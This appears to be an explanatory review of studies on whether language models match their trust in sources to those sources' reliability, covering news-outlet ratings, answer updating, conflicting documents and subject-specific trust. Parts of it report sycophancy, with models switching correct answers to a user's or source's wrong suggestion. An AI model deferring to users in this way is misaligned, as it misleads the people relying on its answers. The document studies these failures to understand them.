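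Song and colleagues showed one way a model could come to prefer a named source. They trained three models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with one of two invented shop names. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the requirements equally well. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models showed no preference. This balanced training also removed most of an existing preference for Amazon, which the models chose 54% to 63% of the time before the training and 50% to 52% after.

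The graders in this experiment rewarded only better products, not the shop itself. If human raters tend to prefer answers based on Wikipedia because those answers are usually better, a model could learn to favour Wikipedia in the same way, even on subjects where its articles are weak.

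## Whether models' trust matches source reliability

Schuster and colleagues found that models usually favour government agencies over social media users, although repetition can reverse this preference. Such a preference is justified only if the favoured source is right more often. To match its trust to reliability, a model has to know how reliable a source is, use that knowledge when judging the source's claims, and adjust for each claim's subject. A model may call a tabloid unreliable when asked and still repeat its stories. It may also rate an encyclopedia sensibly overall but trust it equally on chemistry and border disputes.

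### Asking models to rate news outlets

The simplest way to test what a model knows about sources is to ask it to rate them. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. They asked the models to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if they did not know the site. They then compared the answers with a score that other researchers had built from six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which assess news outlets.

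For the 3,077 news sites that every model rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts', where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation between models was higher, at 0.79. The models' ratings therefore share patterns that the experts' ratings do not, perhaps because the models learned from similar text.

Larger models declined to rate sites more often, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models confused aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, with aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site. All the models declined more often when a site was less popular, but the ratings they did give were not clearly less accurate for obscure sites.

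A test on famous outlets produced a higher correlation. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested a small vision-language model on screenshots of the same articles under the names of eight outlets. The model's credibility judgments correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but with so few outlets the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The test was also fairly easy, because it set outlets such as Reuters against tabloids such as the *National Enquirer*. Even so, the model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the experts' order.

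### Moving an answer towards a claim

A model that knows an outlet's reputation might still ignore it when answering. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tests this with 4,248 questions that have numerical answers, from trivia to national statistics, and 132 news outlets. Half the outlets have high expert ratings and half have lower ones. Each half has equal numbers of outlets at three levels of popularity, which lets the researchers separate popularity from reliability. Each trial has four steps:

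1. The researchers ask the model a question and record its first answer, the prior.
2. They multiply the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim.
3. They tell the model that a particular outlet said the answer is that number, and ask what it thinks now.
4. They record the second answer, the posterior.

We can describe the change with a simple rule:

posterior = prior + α × (claim − prior)

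The weight α is 0 if the claim doesn't change the model's answer and 1 if the model's answer changes to match the claim. Suppose the question is how many countries Africa has. The true answer is 54, the model first answers 50, and an outlet claims 108. If the model then answers 79, it has moved half the distance from 50 to 108, so α is 0.5.

The paper uses this rule only in a simulation of how much models would gain from better judgment. Its scores for real models use the size of the change, which is 29 in this example, and the claim's improvement on the first answer:

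improvement = |prior − truth| − |claim − truth|

Here the improvement is 4 − 54 = −50, so the claim is much worse than the model's own answer. A claim of 54 would have an improvement of 4.

| Score | What it measures | Chance | Range across 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | Correlation between the size of the change and the outlet's expert rating | 0 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Reliability propensity | How often the better-rated of two outlets causes the larger change, for the same question and multiplier | 50% | 51% to 52% |
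| Truth discernment | Correlation between the size of the change and the claim's improvement | 0 | −0.25 to 0.22 |
| Truth propensity | How often the claim with the greater improvement causes the larger change | 50% | 40% to 55% |
| Correct defence | How often the model keeps a correct first answer when the claim is false | 50% | 53% to 92% |

Across all the models, the size of the change in their answers was almost uncorrelated with an outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). The models moved their answers about as far for an unreliable outlet as for a reliable one. When they changed a wrong answer, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it.

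Newer models mostly had better truth discernment but not better source discernment. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Model size had mixed effects. GPT-4o had higher source discernment than its smaller version, but GPT-5 did not. Larger OpenAI models had better truth discernment, while the larger of two Qwen models had worse. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and later models may behave differently.

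The researchers tested whether the models ignored the outlets' reputations because they had only the user's report of what each outlet said. When they told two models that the claim came from the models' own web search, source discernment stayed close to zero.

The truth scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Suppose a model first answers 50. If it fully adopts a true claim of 54, its answer moves by 4. If it moves only a tenth of the way towards a false claim of 108, its answer moves by 5.8. By the paper's measure, the model responded more to the false claim, although it gave that claim a weight of 0.1 and the true claim a weight of 1.

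The source scores do not have this bias, because the experiment assigned outlets to claims independently. But questions with large numbers allow large changes, which adds noise to the correlation. Comparing outlets on the same question and multiplier removes that noise, and the better-rated outlet still caused the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time, counting ties as half. Models left their answers unchanged in 48% of all trials, and the resulting ties pull this figure towards 50%. A model with high confidence in the right answer should also keep that answer when any outlet makes a false claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a model's ordinary replies than about its behaviour on questions it cannot answer.

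Outside information could help most on questions that models answer poorly, but the models made more good updates relative to bad ones on sets of questions where their first answers were more accurate. First answers were 93% more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries. A chatbot may therefore be worst at judging outside claims about the places where its own answers are least accurate.

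### Why models look better by their own ratings

In another version of the experiment, the researchers prompted the model to rate the outlet from 0 to 1, move its answer further for a more reliable outlet, and give its final number in the same reply. Source discernment was 0.089 when measured against the experts' ratings and 0.46 when measured against the model's own.

The two calculations used the same answers and differed only in the ratings. The models' ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts'. Suppose a model rates a careful local newspaper 0.3 and a famous but careless site 0.8, then changes its answer more in response to the famous site. This fits the model's own ratings but not those of the experts, who would rate the newspaper higher.

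Inaccurate ratings may not explain the whole gap. If expert reliability affected the answers only through the models' ratings, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19, about twice the 0.089 observed. This may be because models rate an outlet lower when its claim looks absurd. The absurd claim would then cause both the low rating and the small change in the answer, so 0.46 would overstate the effect of the rating. The 0.41 also comes from comparing whole outlets, which hides differences between individual replies.

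Still, models evidently make more use of what they know about a source when a prompt requires it, though the gain can be small. In a preliminary test, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Weighing whole documents

A single number gives a model little to judge except the outlet's name. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models whole documents with web addresses. GPT-4o had written them about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the styles of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and unsigned conspiracy writing. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources, and the test had three tasks:

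- **Ignoring a bad source.** Only an untrustworthy document answers the question, so the model should decline to answer.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the model should give the reliable one's.
- **Writing a summary.** Each document has its own facts, and the model should leave out those from the unreliable one.

The table gives the error rates when 4chan was the unreliable source and Wikipedia, where the task included a reliable source, was the other.

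| Model | Ignoring a bad source | Resolving a contradiction | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 2.5% | 50.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they resolved contradictions well. But o3 almost always repeated a number from 4chan when it had no better source, and used 4chan's facts in half of its summaries. It favoured good sources over bad ones but didn't treat the bad ones as unreliable. A person whose only source was a 4chan post might also report its number as a guess, but the prompts told the models to say that they didn't know. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

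Models did worse on real news. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, then inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give Reuters's version 24.0% of the time, compared with an average of 9.3% on the invented documents. News articles resemble each other more than an encyclopedia resembles 4chan, which may have made the sources harder to tell apart.

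When asked separately, the models could say which sources were better, but they did not always use that judgment. In one case, Gemini wrote that Reuters was more trustworthy than the other source but still answered that it didn't know what colour shirt Colin Powell had worn. In another, it noted that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, then drafted a summary that hinted at a grant programme from the story and mentioned the programme by name in the final version.

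Models can make the same mistake when the warning sign is in the evidence itself. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four people estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one example, the others put it at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49%, with a margin of error of 0.03 points either way. With a sample of 2,400 customers, the margin should be about two points. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's influence as:

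influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average)

An influence score of 0 means the model sided with the others, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the margin seemed suspiciously small, but still estimated 52% to 55%. The midpoint gives an influence score of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.86.

All six models identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time when asked for a statistical review of such a claim on its own. In the chat, adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method still increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. The review may overstate how well the models detect errors in normal use, since they also criticised something in every valid claim.

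Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models to check the statistics made them more sceptical in general and did not teach them to separate good evidence from bad. That seems too strong for at least one model, Claude Opus 4.5. Telling it to check reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. For Sonnet 4.5, the reductions were 0.15 and 0.17 respectively, which fits the conclusion much better.

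### When the prompt gives a source's accuracy

Models respond more sensibly when they are told a source's record than when they have to recall it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that each had answered correctly. They added a sentence in which a source gave a plausible wrong answer, and stated that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

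The models also followed references presented as authoritative, such as a textbook or "a carefully fact-checked encyclopedia entry", more often than a user's unsupported opinion. When a user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

This helps explain the results for news outlets. A stated accuracy of 90% gives the model a number to use, while an outlet's name requires it to recall a reputation that it may never have learned or may have learned incorrectly. The two experiments also differ in that Shapira and colleagues used newer models and a large, explicit difference in accuracy (20% versus 90%).

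Trust that rises with accuracy can still be too high or too low. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a source with 90% accuracy contradicts the model. If the model is 80% sure of its own answer, the odds are 4 to 1 for its answer and 9 to 1 for the source's, so it should switch. If it is 95% sure, the odds for its own answer are 19 to 1, so it should not switch. We can't tell from the share of changed answers whether trust is calibrated unless we also know how confident the model was. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark that uses fictional scenarios with conflicting evidence, similarly cautions against treating sensitivity to cues in that evidence as a measure of factual correctness.

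Models from the same developer differed greatly in how much they trusted sources. In one test, the suggested answer was right half the time. When its source was described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion in 98% of cases and Opus 5 in 27%. Unless the two models differed greatly in how sure they were of their own answers, at least one of them gave such sources too much or too little weight.

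Opus 5 also followed a user's suggestion less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78%). Shapira and colleagues found a related connection in two small open models when they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users' mistaken beliefs. The models then deferred to users less often, but they also followed credible sources less, even when a source would have corrected a mistake. Making a model less gullible may therefore make it less likely to accept good evidence.

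### Trust that varies by subject

A source that is reliable on one subject may know little about another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how much a source's good record on one subject makes models trust it on others. Each prompt described an invented village where two people, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level every week. In a 20-week log, one had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated the truth of various claims, each endorsed by Oren or Teo, from 0 to 100.

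Some claims were new river forecasts. Others attributed village events to natural causes, such as goat pens that spread a summer fever, or to spiritual ones, such as spirits from the burial ground. The table shows how many points higher the models rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
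| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the log to judge new forecasts. Five also used it to judge claims about natural causes, but barely used it for claims about spiritual ones. So models do not apply one level of trust to everything a source says, but their distinctions may be too coarse. Someone who can forecast a river does not necessarily know what causes fevers, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster as much extra trust on causes in the village as on the river. Similarly, a model might disregard an encyclopedia's record on chemistry for questions about ghosts but still rely on it for border disputes.

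The gap between natural and spiritual causes could also arise because the models gave spiritual claims such low starting ratings that an endorsement could barely raise them. To test this, Guan told the models that they had always lived in a village where people believed in spirits. This raised the ratings of spiritual claims that nobody endorsed. The gap disappeared in Qwen but remained in Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, so low starting ratings probably explain only Qwen's result. In this version, the models may have been role-playing a villager instead of weighing the evidence.

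A source's account of its methods also affected how much the models trusted it. All six models gave less extra credit to the better forecaster's natural explanations if that person said a river spirit had supplied the forecasts than if the person had read a measuring post, even though the record in the log was the same in both cases.

Another of Guan's experiments suggests that models partly judge expertise by vocabulary. The models rated meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. When answering as themselves, all six rated the spiritual leader as more credible, whereas people in an earlier study had favoured the scientist. After Guan rewrote the statements with terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", four models rated the physicist higher, one rated the two equally and one still rated the spiritual leader slightly higher. The new statements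 were just as meaningless, so the models were matching the speaker to the words rather than to any knowledge in the statements. Each version had only two statements, too few to show how general this is.

The prompts in these experiments included the record or the speaker's profession. To judge Wikipedia by subject, a model would instead need to have learned where Wikipedia is weak. Khan and colleagues' results for research journals suggest that models can learn such limits for specialised sources, but their results for general news outlets are less encouraging.

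### What the ratings leave out

Most of these tests treat experts' ratings of news outlets as correct. The ratings that Yang and Menczer used agree closely with one another, which is some reason to trust them, but people disagree about what makes an outlet credible. Yang and Menczer found that all nine models favoured liberal outlets. They measured this as the difference between a model's rating and the experts', so the result would not show any political lean that models and experts share. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican also shifted its ratings towards outlets favoured by that side.

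In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compared three models' ratings of 47 outlets with the views of experts and different political camps. This comparison can show whose opinions a model's ratings resemble, but not which outlets make more mistakes.

An outlet's rating is also a poor estimate of its reliability on a particular question. Some questions in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* asked for statistics such as a country's pupil-teacher ratio in 1984, and a newspaper's reputation for political reporting is weak evidence of its accuracy on such a number. The researchers acknowledge that credibility can depend on the claim. They chose news outlets partly because news covers many subjects, and they had no large set of subject-specific ratings to use instead.

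A test that uses a single reliability score for each source could even penalise good judgment. The encyclopedia mentioned earlier is right 96% of the time on chemistry but only 64% on border disputes. A test that used only the encyclopedia's overall score would give a model no credit for correctly trusting it more on chemistry, and could give full marks to a model that trusted it equally on both subjects.

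Researchers also disagree about how to judge a model that changes its answer. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* rewards changes that bring the answer closer to the truth, and most of the American chatbot users in its survey agreed with this standard. Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the evidence the model had at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. By their standard, a model that abandons a correct guess after a highly reliable source contradicts it may have reasoned well. The difference matters most for obscure subjects, where a model's correct answer is more likely to be luck.

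Comparing news outlets with encyclopedias has limits, because a newspaper has editors who answer for what it prints, while two Wikipedia articles may have had entirely different authors and very different amounts of checking. GPT-4o wrote all the "Wikipedia" documents in the SMeL Test, so they do not capture this variation. They test how a model reacts to Wikipedia's name and style, and those reactions differed between models. When Reddit contradicted the encyclopedia, Gemini 2.5 Pro made more errors with Wikipedia as the reliable source than with *Britannica* (29.3% vs. 8.0%), while Llama 3.3 70B made fewer (33.5% vs. 40.7%).

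A better test would use real Wikipedia articles, on subjects from mathematics to contested history, that specialists had checked for accuracy. Researchers could attribute true and false claims to those articles in the proportions the specialists found, and include questions the model could not already answer. They would record the model's confidence before and after it saw each claim. A model with calibrated trust would end up about 95% confident in claims from a group of articles that was right 95% of the time, and less confident in claims from less accurate articles, even though all were labeled as Wikipedia.
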